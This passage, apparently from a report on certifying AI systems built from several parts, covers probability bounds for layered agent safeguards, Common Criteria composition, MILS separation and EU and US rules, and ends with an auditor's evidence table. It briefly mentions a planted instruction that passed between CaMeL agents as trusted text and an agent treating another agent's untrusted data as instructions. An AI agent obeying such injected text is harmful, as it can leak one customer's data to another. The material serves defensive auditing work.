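The guarantee of each layer is the assumption of the next. The probability that all three guarantees hold is exactly

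P(first) × P(second, given the first) × P(third, given the first two).

The second and third factors apply only to runs that have already passed the earlier layers, which supplies the premise missing from Fields's rule. But because both factors depend on the layers before them, changing the first layer can require measuring both again.

An auditor who knows only how often each guarantee holds overall can use a cruder bound. If each of the three holds 95% of the time, all three hold together at least 85% of the time, because in the worst case the failures never coincide and their 5% rates add up to 15%.

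Bensalem and colleagues try to improve this bound by adding the probabilities that each pair of layers fails together. They present the resulting formula as a lower limit, but it is an upper limit. If all three layers always fail at the same time, each pair fails together 5% of the time, and the formula gives 85% + 15% = 100%, while the true figure is 95%. Adding only the two largest of the three pairwise probabilities would give a valid lower limit, here 95%. The error matters because layers built on the same language model may fail together, as they warn.

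The argument that three layers are necessary rests on three requirements: that the plan is approved before any action, that permission to operate depends on the observed surroundings, and that physical safety depends on actual movement. These requirements are reasonable for a robot, but for an agent that only sends e-mail and reads databases, the third layer has much less to do, and the paper does not derive a limit on leakage between customers.

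Bensalem and colleagues present their bounds as a target for certification, not yet as usable certificates. They leave open how to estimate the probabilities from an agent's steps, which aren't independent, and how to keep the estimates valid as conditions drift. Replacing the language model requires measuring everything again. Their design covers only a single agent. For several agents, they suggest adding a layer that traces each instruction back to a person with authority to give it. Such a layer could have caught the planted instruction that passed from one CaMeL agent to another as trusted text.

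### How security certification handles combined products

Certifiers of conventional software have worked on this problem for much longer. The Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating the security of IT products, has separate requirements for products built from parts that laboratories have already evaluated. One part, the dependent component, relies on services from a base component. The developer lists these services, and evaluators check that the earlier evaluation covered them in the configuration the dependent component needs. They then test the combination and look for weaknesses that arise only when the parts work together.

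Even so, two certificates don't combine into an equally strong certificate for the composed product. In version 3.1 of the standard, the highest assurance package for composed products covers attackers of only "enhanced-basic" ability, while evaluations of single products can cover much stronger attackers.

The MILS approach (Multiple Independent Levels of Security) makes the connections part of the design. A small separation kernel divides a computer into partitions and blocks all communication between them, except through channels the designer has listed. Evaluators examine in depth the kernel and the few partitions that have to enforce a policy themselves, such as a filter between a secret and a public network. A separation kernel needs evidence like the seL4 proof.

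An AI provider could use this approach for its proxies, tools and agents. It would help less with the inference engine. A shared batch puts several customers' data inside one partition, so evaluators would have to examine the whole engine as a trusted part.

### What AI rules ask for

The EU AI Act requires some evidence about how a system's parts connect. Under Annex IV, the provider of a high-risk AI system has to document how its software components build on or feed into each other, and how the system interacts with outside hardware and software. Article 25 requires a written agreement in which suppliers of components promise the provider the information and technical access it needs. An auditor could use this evidence, but the Act sets no test for whether guarantees about the parts imply a guarantee about the whole.

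Fields argues that the Act implicitly requires such a test. He points to its articles on foreseeable risks, automatic logging, and accuracy and security, which apply to the system as a whole. This is his own legal interpretation, and he licenses a product that would meet the requirement.

His timetable is also partly out of date. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026), the duties for high-risk systems now start on 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028.

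The technical detail is supposed to come from harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write to help companies comply. Fields reported in February 2026 that these standards were late, that six were on a fast track with a target of late 2026, and that none dealt with safety in systems of several models. In the United States, organisations that follow NIST's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework are expected to identify and document risk controls for components, including those from third parties, but the framework contains no rule for combining the results. Fields also cites two sections of the 2026 defence authorisation act that call for AI security rules at the Department of Defense, and says that neither section specifies a method for composed systems.

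### What an auditor would need

If every component has passed its clauses, the auditor would still need the following evidence to decide whether A and B are isolated in the service as a whole.

| Evidence | Who could supply it | A failure it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Everything each customer can observe, including delays, token counts and direct access to the hardware | Provider | A timing leak that tests of the text miss |
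| A map of all connections and shared state, including proxies, gateways and random seeds | Provider and resellers | A gateway that makes many customers look like one |
| For each connection, a match between the sender's guarantee and the receiver's assumption, for the same observer and configuration | Makers of both parts | An agent that treats another agent's untrusted data as instructions |
| Limits that hold for every allowed input, or measurements on live inputs where no attacker chooses them | Makers of the parts | The summariser that fails on tables |
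| For each loop, a clean starting state and a step-by-step argument, or a gain matrix with the resulting bound | Provider | A memory that still holds B's data |
| A check of all the agents' permissions pooled together | Operator of the agents | Two harmless permissions that together let records out |
| A total for a whole session and for several accounts acting together | Provider | Small timing signals that add up |
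| A list of the changes that invalidate each result | Everyone above | A new processor with registers that nobody clears |

The third item may be the hardest to get, because the two parts often belong to different companies, and neither company wants to reveal its design. The Common Criteria offer a partial model, since a laboratory can examine confidential evidence that the companies don't show each other. But if a GPU maker promises nothing about data left in memory or about timing, the auditor has no guarantee to check against the engine's assumption, and has to test the GPU and engine together for each new GPU model.
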